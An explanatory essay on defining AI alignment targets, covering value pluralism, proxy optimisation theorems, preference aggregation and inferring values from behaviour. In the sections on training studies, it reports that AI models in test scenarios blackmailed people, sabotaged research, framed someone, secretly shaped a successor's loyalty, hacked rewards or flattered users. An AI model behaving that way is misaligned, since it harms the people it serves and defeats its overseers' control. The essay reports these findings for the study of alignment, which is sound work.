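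In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including one about abortion, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. About the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked the wisest. Cards from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked near the top, although nobody had labelled these women experts. The trial supports the claim that people with different politics can accept such a process. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, so the trial provides little evidence of how an AI would apply the cards to situations that no participant discussed.

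The alignment researcher Abram Demski goes further and leaves every level of the target open to correction. If the owner tells her robot that she gave a job a bad rating because she was tired, she corrects a judgement about her values. If she adds that the robot should ignore all ratings she gives late at night, she corrects how it learns her values. If she later complains that it puts every inconvenient opinion down to tiredness, she corrects how it applies the rule about late ratings. Demski expects any fixed scoring rule to fail under enough optimisation, and any fixed way of interpreting feedback to misinterpret some of it. He concludes that the AI should stay uncertain at every level and use lessons from one level to inform the others, because people cannot give separate feedback on infinitely many levels. The AI's beliefs would also be open to correction, including even a simplicity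 prior.

A commenter objected that a system able to revise everything would have nothing to constrain it, while a formal system has to hold some assumptions fixed. Demski replied by comparing his idea to a computer, whose hardware is fixed but can run almost any program. Similarly, the learning process would have a fixed base but could learn any particular way of choosing between hypotheses. Mathematics would describe how the AI learns, and people's corrections would supply the content. Demski accepts that this would never completely specify human values, which fits the view, discussed in the next section, that no single formal object can represent them. The proposal consists mainly of requirements, and no system yet meets them all.

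### How far trained values carry

If pretraining supplies much of the meaning, changing the text should change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models two groups of questions about situations in which an AI assistant could act well or take a tempting wrong action, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own values. The added documents, about 1% of the training text, were synthetic articles, lectures and stories about AIs in situations like those in the first group. The second group came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

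| Text about AI | Wrong choices, first group | Wrong choices, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Some of the difference remained after both models received the same fine-tuning. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the aligned documents made the wrong choice 9% of the time on the first group, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

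These were multiple-choice questions with two options, and the effect may not extend much beyond them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test in which researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and added 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later fine-tuning. They then trained the model to reason about mathematics and code. The expected differences appeared on the original questions but were smaller. In more realistic conversations, documents about aligned and misaligned AI had mostly similar effects, and both left the model slightly better behaved than no documents did. When the model acted as an agent, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that more documents might have had a larger effect, but Tice and colleagues had got most of their effect from midtraining alone.

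Anthropic had better results with documents about its constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They concluded that earlier Claude models had failed in these scenarios because nearly all their safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so in a dramatic scenario with tools, the models acted as pretraining text had led them to expect an AI to act. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

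Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always behaved well only reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. When the answers also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma but faced none itself, worked as well. However, when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These results suggest that written principles can generalise further than examples of the right action, provided that training conveys the reasons behind them.

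Reinforcement learning can also have broad effects. In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary run. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one trained with the same computing power but without the trait data. Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone improved results on deception and on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored).

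Training a model on one value can also change its behavior in unwanted ways. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such side effects. They trained separate copies of four base models on each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, using either preference pairs or demonstrations. They then tested every copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

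Suppose a model sides with honesty in a fraction *a* of the relevant scenarios, and in a fraction *a*′ after training on some other value, such as kindness. The effect of kindness training on honesty is

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if *a*′ ≥ *a*, and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* otherwise.

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives *G* = 0.5, meaning training closed half the remaining gap. A fall from 0.4 to 0.1 gives −0.75. Liu and colleagues calculated *G* for 49 trained values against all 66.

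Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of only 0.05. Similarity between persona vectors, which capture how a model's internal activity differs between answers that express a value and answers that oppose it, predicted them better. Its correlation with the measured effects was 0.45, where the best possible score for a method of this kind was about 0.89. So the public can debate the wording of a principle, but that wording gives almost no indication of what else will change when a developer trains a model on it.

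Liu and colleagues also used the vectors to study combinations of values. They trained one model on each of 64 targets, each made up of six values. When the researchers inserted an answer that violated a model's target into the conversation, the model was more likely to keep to the target afterwards if its six values had similar vectors (a correlation of 0.43). The study left out values such as avoiding catastrophic risks to humanity, because models refused to write the opposing answers it needed.

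Liu and colleagues also cite two attempts to steer generalisation with documents. Cho and colleagues used midtraining on descriptions of the desired principles to improve what models learned from later alignment training. Li and colleagues used documents about a model following its specification to help it generalise from a single principle to the whole specification.

### When an almost correct target fails

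All these tests measure how a model behaves in situations that researchers choose. A powerful optimiser would search for the situation that scores highest, which may be one where the score is wrong. People often call this danger Goodhart's law. Optimising for a proxy can lead to bad outcomes by the standard the proxy was meant to represent.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and an AI whose reward depends on only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, the attributes missing from the reward end up at their lowest possible level. They also prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off,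 whatever the starting point.

Suppose the household robot has 40 hours a week to divide between cleaning, cooking, repairs and filing. The owner's utility is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the hours spent on each task, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the last. The proxy is the same sum without filing.

| Hours on cleaning, cooking and repairs (each) | Hours on filing | Proxy | Owner's utility |
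|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| 13 | 1 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 13.3 | 0.1 | 11.20 | 7.9 |
| 13.333 | 0.001 | 11.21 | 1.2 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the owner's utility, because the robot was spending too long on filing. After the second row, each step lowers her utility, and once the robot spends less than about 48 minutes a week on filing, she is worse off than at the start. The last step raises the proxy by 0.01 and lowers her utility by more than 6 points. Her utility has no lower limit as filing time approaches zero, so continued optimisation eventually leaves her worse off than at any starting point where the robot spent some time on filing.

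That conclusion depends on the shape of her utility function. If her utility were the sum of the hours, every division of the 40 hours would be equally good and the proxy would do no harm. If it were the sum of their square roots, ending all filing would give her a utility of about 10.95. This is worse than the first row, which would score 11.29, but better than starting with 37 hours of filing and one hour of each of the other activities, which would score 9.08.

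Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain by changing the proxy at regular intervals in response to how the AI allocates resources. The owner could add filing to the proxy once she noticed the papers piling up. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS mostly liked the paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), but the meta-review records doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

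A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) compare a human value function *f* with an AI's value function *g*, which has passed some test of similarity to *f*. An optimiser with power *k* shifts probability towards states that *g* scores highly. One such optimiser gives state *x* a probability proportional to *p*(*x*)*e*^(*k*·*g*(*x*)), where *p* is the starting distribution. They call *g* η-catastrophic if the expected value of *f* ends up no higher than η as *k* grows without limit, for every optimiser that meets their definition and every starting distribution that gives all states some chance. They call *g* catastrophic if the expected value of *f* is driven to the lowest value of *f*.

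Their first theorem covers a finite set of states *X*, with values from 0 to 1, and a test that *g* passes if it differs from *f* in at most a fraction β of the states. If *f* is not constant and people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic *g* can pass whenever the test allows even one error (β is at least 1/|*X*|). If *m* states are perfect and *f* takes at least three different values, the threshold rises to (*m* + 1)/|*X*|.

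In their example, an AI controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. With the exponential optimiser and a uniform start, the expected human value is 0.50 at *k* = 0, about 0.26 at *k* = 10 and below 0.01 at *k* = 50. Ten switches would allow 1,024 settings, so a test would need to require an error rate below 0.1% to exclude every function that is wrong about just one setting.

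With continuous states, no test of this kind is strict enough. Cross and colleagues consider a world described by *n* numbers between 0 and 1, and require the probability that *f* and *g* differ by more than α, on a state sampled from a probability density, to be less than β. For any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic *g* meets this requirement. Such a *g* can roughly copy *f* but have a spike at the worst state, thin enough that the samples almost never land on it.

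Their third result concerns an AI whose proxy objective includes all the right attributes but trades them off differently than humans would. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this sort exists exactly when some combination on the Pareto frontier has a human value of η or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of combinations where improving one attribute means giving up some of another. A restaurant AI whose objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction might serve as many cheap meals as possible and leave the customers miserable. A complete catastrophe is possible only if the set of possible combinations has an unusual shape.

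These theorems show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Training seems unlikely to produce a function with a thin spike at the worst state, because networks tend to learn simple functions. The broad improvements that Jagadeesh and colleagues found are some evidence that training often produces a better proxy, although their benchmarks would probably miss a rare spike too.

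### Whether current systems meet the assumptions

No current system optimises without limit. Training runs end, and developers often penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick an action from the best few per cent instead of the very best. But the owner in the example was worse off long before optimisation reached its limit, and modest optimisation can do damage in practice. In Verma's run, accuracy fell while the training score held steady, and in 2023 Gao and colleagues measured how the losses from optimising a proxy grow in GPT-3 models.

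Current systems do face trade-offs between goods. An answer has limited space, and a robot has limited hours. Liu and colleagues also found many scenarios in which following one principle in Anthropic's constitution meant going against another.

The assumption that a proxy ignores something completely fits reward models less well, because a reward model reads the whole answer and can respond to anything visible there, including qualities that nobody listed. It has much less information about effects that appear only later or fall on other people. Reward models probably give things the wrong weight more often than they ignore them completely. If the robot's proxy gave filing 1% of the weight of each other task, the robot would end up doing about eight minutes of filing a week, and the owner's utility would stop falling at 8.3, which is still worse than where she started.

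Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also assumes a fixed proxy, whereas developers revise their data and documents between models. Such revision resembles the paper's interactive solution, and it works as long as people notice what is being neglected. The owner could not detect the neglect from the proxy score, which rises in every row of the table, so she would have to look for her papers.

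## The case that no single formal object can hold human values

The robot stopped filing because its proxy left filing out. Even if the proxy had included every chore and measured each one perfectly, someone would still have had to decide how much cooking an hour of filing is worth. That may be easy for chores, but value pluralists argue that there is often no correct exchange rate between values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty, so a better definition could not supply one.

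### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued for pluralism in *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) explains his view that basic values are often incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. On this view, someone who knew every relevant fact and thought about liberty and security for a lifetime might still not find the right weighting, because no right weighting exists.

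A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives every outcome a number, and of any two numbers either one is higher or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of a woman who could stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose she prefers neither. A utility function then has to make the options equal, *u*(stay) = *u*(move). Now add €100 to the first option. She prefers staying with €100 to staying without it, so

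*u*(stay + €100) > *u*(stay) = *u*(move),

and she should now want to stay. But €100 would hardly settle such a choice, and she is probably as torn as before. No assignment of numbers fits all her judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite experiments that found such gaps in real people.

A defender of utility functions can say that gaps are irrational because they leave a person open to exploitation. The woman might swap "stay + €100" for "move", since she prefers neither, and then swap "move" for plain "stay". She would have lost €100 through two trades that each seemed acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, which would lead her to refuse the second swap. If that reply works, rationality does not require comparing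 every pair of options, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply to her.

This does not establish that her values are incommensurable. She may have a definite ranking and hesitate because she is unsure what it is.

### The specification trap

Spizzirri combines pluralism with two other difficulties. The first, discussed in the next section, is that facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose. The second builds on the frame problem from early AI research, which was how a system could work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In what is called the extended frame problem, Spizzirri argues that a capable AI will change the world in ways that make its own value concepts outdated.

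For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system might later learn to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could then mean either clear or faithful, and the training didn't distinguish the two because nobody had needed to. The meaning of consent can become ambiguous in a similar way. Users who become attached to an assistant may approve things they would have refused without that attachment, which meets the developers' written definition of consent but perhaps doesn't give users the control that consent is meant to protect.

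There are partial fixes for each difficulty. Spizzirri argues that each one depends on something that another difficulty rules out.

| Difficulty | Usual fix | Spizzirri's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Choices do not settle what is right | Collect richer data about choices | The data contain conflicts between plural values, and raters describe them in old concepts |
| Values have no common scale | Keep several objectives separate | Data cannot determine which objectives to use or how much each matters, and the objectives change meaning |
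| Concepts go out of date | Keep collecting data and retraining | Newer data about choices still do not settle what is right |

Spizzirri objects only to specifications that are closed to revision. A specification is closed if its objective and concepts are fixed, even if the system's weights keep changing. Monthly retraining only replaces one closed specification with another. Spizzirri considers closed specifications good enough for limited tools that people monitor, but not for autonomous systems. With an open specification, the system would revise its concepts through continuing contact with people and with the consequences of its actions.

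Spizzirri acknowledges that this proves only that the known fixes undermine one another, not that every closed approach must fail. Even the narrower claim is doubtful in places, because conflicting data may accurately reflect conflicting values, and a formal object that allows for gaps could record them.

The extended frame problem is more convincing against specifications that list what is good than against those that name a procedure. Yudkowsky wrote down coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, but it refers to what people would want if they knew more, which depends on everything there is to know, including the difference between clear and faithful explanations. Spizzirri replies that rival procedures give different results and that behaviour cannot show which is correct. That is a serious problem, close to the one Carlsmith raised about idealisation, but it is different from the problem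 of concepts going out of date.

Pluralism also gives no particular reason to prefer an open specification. An open system still has to choose between liberty and security when it acts, as Spizzirri concedes, though it could revisit the choice later. Its method for revising its values would be a program that someone could write down. Demski accepted that his own open-ended proposal would need a fixed base of this kind. Spizzirri recognises the objection that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution, and leaves the design to later papers.

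Spizzirri cites a 2025 study as evidence that the danger is real. In that study, leading AI models misbehaved far more often when they had tools and could act for themselves. But the misbehaviour could result from poor training toward a good specification. Kutasov and colleagues later greatly reduced misbehaviour in such scenarios by training on better reasoning about ethics, without making the specification open in Spizzirri's sense.

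### A cycle among three people

Combining several people's values raises a separate problem, even if each person can rank every option. Suppose three people share the household robot, and it has one free hour.

| Resident | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | filing | cooking | repairs |
| Ben | cooking | repairs | filing |
| Caro | repairs | filing | cooking |

Ana and Caro prefer filing to cooking, Ana and Ben prefer cooking to repairs, and Ben and Caro prefer repairs to filing. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. A reward function that matched every majority would need *r*(filing) > *r*(cooking) > *r*(repairs) > *r*(filing), which is impossible.

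Developers would usually fit a reward to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers *a* to *b* with probability

*e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*)).

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that fitting this model amounts to minimising the sum of ln(1 + *e*^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))) over all the cases in which somebody preferred *a* to *b*. In the cycle, let *x*, *y* and *z* be the reward of filing minus cooking, cooking minus repairs, and repairs minus filing. Two residents agree with each of these comparisons and one disagrees, so a difference of *x* contributes

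2 ln(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) + ln(1 + *e*^*x*) = 3 ln(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) + *x*.

The differences *x*, *y* and *z* always add up to zero, so the last terms cancel and the total is 3 times the sum of ln(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), ln(1 + *e*^(−*y*)) and ln(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The total is lowest when all three differences are zero, so the fitted reward is the same for every chore, even though no resident is indifferent between any two.

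That result depends on having equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. If the developers happen to collect ten times as many comparisons of filing with cooking, from the same residents in the same proportions, the best fit has *x* ≈ 0.59 and *y* = *z* ≈ −0.29.

| Comparison | Residents who agree | Fitted probability, equal data | Fitted probability, ten times as much data on filing and cooking |
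|---|---|---|---|
| Filing over cooking | 67% | 50% | 64% |
| Cooking over repairs | 67% | 50% | 43% |
| Repairs over filing | 67% | 50% | 43% |

Filing now has the highest reward, so a robot that maximises reward will file, even though two of the three residents would rather it did repairs. The choice of which questions to ask most often decided this outcome, since nobody's preferences have changed.

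Information about how strongly people feel can break the cycle. Suppose each resident gives 1 to their favourite and 0 to their least favourite, and that Ana and Caro give their second choices 0.5 while Ben gives repairs 0.9. The totals are 1.5 for filing, 1.5 for cooking and 1.9 for repairs, so repairs wins. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, supports adding utilities. If everyone has a utility function, everyone shares the same beliefs, and the AI has a utility function that respects unanimous preferences, then the AI's function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ana's numbers count double, the totals become 2.5, 2.0 and 1.9, and filing wins instead. Someone has to justify treating Ana's 1 and Ben's 1 as the same amount, and the comparisons provide no information about that.

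### Conditions that preference learning can break

Cycles are hard for any method, but Ge and colleagues show that standard preference learning can also fail when there is no cycle. They test it against two conditions from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, then *a* gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, then the model must produce it.

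The second condition fails in a simple case. Three raters rank answers A, B, C in that order, and two rank them B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, so the condition requires the ranking A, B, C. With equal numbers of comparisons and no restriction on the rewards, the Bradley–Terry model orders answers by how many comparisons they win. A wins 6, B wins 7 and C wins 2, so B gets the highest reward, even though most raters prefer A to B. The Borda count, a voting method that gives answers points for their place in each ranking, produces the same order. Although the condition is reasonable, one could defend breaking it here, since everyone ranks B first or second while two raters rank A last.

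Violating Pareto optimality is harder to defend, and it can happen when the reward has a restricted form. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. They prove that a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, can violate both conditions.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use an example with a single rater to explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Suppose two numbers describe each answer, its detail and its accuracy, and the rater's score is the accuracy plus half the detail.

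| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Rater's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The fitted reward can use any weights whose squares add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve *a*, which differs from the other answers mainly in detail, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail. The fitted reward therefore ranks *b* above *c*, although the only rater prefers *c*. With several raters, the weights stay small without an imposed limit, because whenever raters disagree about two answers, a large difference in reward fits some of them very badly.

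Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles as voters. An answer could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward, even if the comparisons applied both principles perfectly. The same problem can occur with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width above one. Under suitable assumptions, linear rewards do satisfy Pareto optimality if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount, but majority consistency can still fail.

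These failures come from particular fitting methods. Ge and colleagues design another rule that satisfies both conditions when each rater's ranking comes from some linear reward. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it tries answers in order of how many majority comparisons they win, and skips any that would make it impossible for a linear reward to respect unanimous preferences.

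*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead adds a separate adjustment to the linear reward for each answer and looks for the smallest adjustments that satisfy the conditions. If there is a cycle, the method drops enough majority preferences to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. The adjustments exist only for answers in the data, so developers can use only the linear part on new answers. On one dataset of real preferences, a version of the method designed for new answers produced 16% fewer violations than the linear Bradley–Terry model. The remaining violations matter most for a target that has to apply to answers outside its data.

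### Impossibility theorems and partial orderings

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks AI may be able to avoid Arrow's result, partly because it could compare how strongly different people feel. Eckersley is more worried about theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. These theorems would apply even if one person made every decision.

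One of these theorems, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four populations. Welfare above zero means a life is worth living.

| Population | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 100 each |
| Q | the same 1,000, plus 1,000,000 others | 101 each, and 1 each |
| R | 1,001,000 | 2 each |
| S | 1,001,000 | 3 each |

Q seems no worse than P, since the original people gain and the added lives are worth living. R seems at least as good as Q, because it replaces extreme inequality with equality and has more total welfare. S is better than R, because everyone is better off. But many people believe that some population of very happy people, such as P, is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, such as S. These four judgements form a cycle, so no utility function can satisfy them all.

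One response is to give up a judgement by accepting, as some philosophers do, that S is better than P. Someone who accepts this can still use a utility function. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree so much about it. Learning from human feedback does not avoid the choice, because a learned reward function also ranks every outcome.

Eckersley's remedy is to let the AI be uncertain about its objective. One version uses a partial ordering, which can treat two outcomes as incomparable. Leaving only P and S incomparable would not work, because the other three judgements together imply that S is better than P. Eckersley proves that at least two judgements in any such circle have to be left open.

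The other version gives each possible ranking a probability. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four judgements, so the chances of breaking each one add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. For a circle of *n* + 1 judgements, that 25% becomes 1/(*n* + 1).

This version can represent the three residents much better than a single reward. If Ana's, Ben's and Caro's rankings each have probability 1/3, filing beats cooking with probability 2/3, cooking beats repairs with probability 2/3, and repairs beats filing with probability 2/3. These probabilities match the data exactly, and each majority preference fails with probability 1/3, the minimum for a circle of three. The probabilities measure disagreement rather than doubt about a correct ranking, but the mathematics is the same.

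A set of utility functions is one formal object that can represent plural or conflicting values, if one outcome counts as better only when every function in the set ranks it higher. For example, a woman might have to choose between living in a country with more political freedom and one with more material security. If one function favours freedom and another favours security, neither country is better for her, and an extra €100 with either choice doesn't change that.

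Spizzirri accepts that such objects can represent plural values but argues that they only postpone the problem, because the AI still has to choose when it acts. It can use hidden weights, which brings back the common scale, ask a person every time, which is slow, or choose arbitrarily, which Spizzirri considers giving up on alignment. The last claim is hard to reconcile with pluralism. If neither option is better, "either is acceptable" can be the complete answer, and an arbitrary choice is consistent with it.

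Even if each arbitrary choice is acceptable on its own, a robot that broke every tie in Ana's favour would be unfair to Ben and Caro. Eckersley lists several ways to act under uncertainty, including doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and asking for supervision, and admits that none is ideal. The robot could take the action most likely to be best if it is ahead by some margin, and otherwise ask the residents. Each of the three chores has a 1/3 chance of being best, so the robot would always ask. Whoever writes the specification must choose the margin and decide what the robot does if the residents reply by repeating their three rankings.

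### Norms for a particular role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not have the robot rank everything in its owners' lives. They think preferences result from people's values and reasons, so they treat preferences as evidence about those values rather than as the target of alignment. In their model, people judge options by separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, weigh these against one another where they can, and then decide. Weighing is often easy in a narrow setting like buying groceries, and a reward function may work well there. The reward function becomes unreliable when developers extend it to someone's whole life.

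They propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without manipulating them or harming others. When an assistant helps with a hard choice like that between the two countries, it should explain the options and leave the decision to the user.

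Norms can also differ from what most people say they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a case where most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. It might still be right to let the copyright holders veto it.

This makes the original desk case easier. A norm against destroying people's papers without asking rules out throwing them in the bin, and nobody has to say how much a tidy room is worth. The norm doesn't settle how the robot should spend its free hour, but the residents could agree to take turns without needing a shared ranking of chores.

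The proposal still requires someone to define where a role ends, who counts as affected, and what makes an agreement fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two standards of fairness. One requires everyone to gain compared with a fair starting position, which itself needs defining. The other requires that the agreement be justified to each person in a way nobody could reasonably reject, but people may disagree about what is reasonable. When there is no actual agreement, they suggest using the norms that people would agree on. This is a form of indirect normativity, so the result could depend on how one imagines the negotiation. Their most practical route to a general assistant is to train it on human judgements about good assistance, which lets data define much of the role.

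### A fair process as the target

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, object that the common targets of following human intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance when an AI affects several parties, and rest on the wrong kind of justification. They argue instead that the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favors principles that come from fair social deliberation, and adds that these may vary with local customs and the AI's purpose.

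This view accepts much of the pluralist argument. People who will never agree on how to rank liberty and security may still agree on how to make decisions about them. Großmann considers this view more plausible than assuming one correct system of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

The example of the three residents shows how much can depend on the definition. Suppose they vote between two chores, and then between the winner and the third.

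| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing or cooking | filing | filing or repairs | repairs |
| Cooking or repairs | cooking | cooking or filing | filing |
| Repairs or filing | repairs | repairs or cooking | cooking |

Each resident has one vote and the majority always wins, but the order of the votes decides the result. The residents could draw lots for the order, which treats all three alike. A specification of the process would have to include that rule and the rules for who may vote, who may propose options and when people can reopen a decision. These rules can all be written down exactly. The votes themselves are facts about the world, and training data could be wrong about what the residents decided.

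Democratic procedures for choosing an AI's values also need justification. CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* summarises a paper in which Kevin Baum and Andre Steingrüber ask whether experts or the people affected should decide what AI systems are aligned with. They find democracy harder to justify than its supporters usually assume, and conclude that neither a purely democratic nor a purely expert approach is enough. The research group MINT reports a related argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who conclude that none of crowdsourcing, learning from human feedback and written constitutions gives an AI enough justification or political legitimacy to take sides where reasonable people disagree about morality.

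A fair process does not have to settle everything. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* examines a decision-support system at the Swedish Public Employment Service. It uses formal tools to discard options that are clearly inferior, and leaves conflicts between fundamental democratic values to public deliberation, with a right of appeal. A partial ordering could identify the inferior options, and the process would decide between options that the ordering does not rank.

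Even principles from a perfectly fair process have to be applied to cases that the participants never discussed. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two datasets of human judgements about AI answers and found that annotators implicitly rank conflicting principles. If the residents agree that the robot should respect privacy and keep shared rooms tidy, somebody still has to decide whether it may open an unmarked envelope on the kitchen table to see whose it is. On Gabriel and Keeling's view, the process could also cover such decisions, for example by letting residents appeal. But the target would then include rulings that nobody has made yet, and the robot would have to predict them or wait.

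## Whether behaviour reveals values

The robot has to start from facts about a resident to predict how they would rule on the unmarked envelope. Similarly, the definition of any alignment target that mentions a person's values needs a rule for deriving those values from facts about the person, such as what she does, what she says or how her brain works.

Behaviour is an obvious place to start looking for a person's values, but different values can produce the same behaviour. The robot's owner may throw out her post unread because she does not care about it, or she may care a great deal but come home too tired to deal with it. Both explanations predict that she will throw it out, but they call for opposite kinds of help.

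### From what people do to what they value

The philosopher David Hume argued that statements about what is never imply a statement about what ought to be, unless one adds a premise that already contains an "ought". This is-ought gap affects value learning twice. First, inferring the owner's values from her behaviour requires deciding which of her actions were mistakes, and that requires a standard of good choice. Second, her values do not determine what the robot ought to do without a further premise, because she might value something cruel. Spizzirri's complaint that people's choices do not settle what is right applies to both steps.

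Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of the first step for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. Under the second assumption, random mistakes average out but systematic ones do not. If the owner bins her post every time she is tired, such a method will infer that she wants it in the bin on those evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without assuming how rational the person is.

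### Every reward function fits every behaviour

A policy π gives the action that a person takes in each state of the world. A reward function *R* gives each combination of state and action a number from −1 to 1. A planner *p* connects the two. It is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, biases and lapses. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the observed policy if

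*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. In the desk example, a single rating of a binned paper would have distinguished reward function A from B, but under this assumption there is no further behaviour to observe.

The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = π. To prove it, let *p*_π be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then *p*_π(*R*) = π for any *R*. Perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. The same point holds for probabilities. The chance of seeing π given *R* is

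P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) P(*p*),

where the sum covers all planners, so the observer needs a probability for each planner before behaviour can count as evidence about *R*.

Suppose post arrives every evening, and the owner opens it when she is rested and bins it when she is tired. The table gives five of the compatible pairs and shows what a robot handling her post would do if it maximised the reward in each row.

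| Explanation | Rested: open, bin | Tired: open, bin | Planner's choice | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ignores the reward and returns π | anything |
| She wants exactly what she does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | highest reward | open if she is rested, bin if tired |
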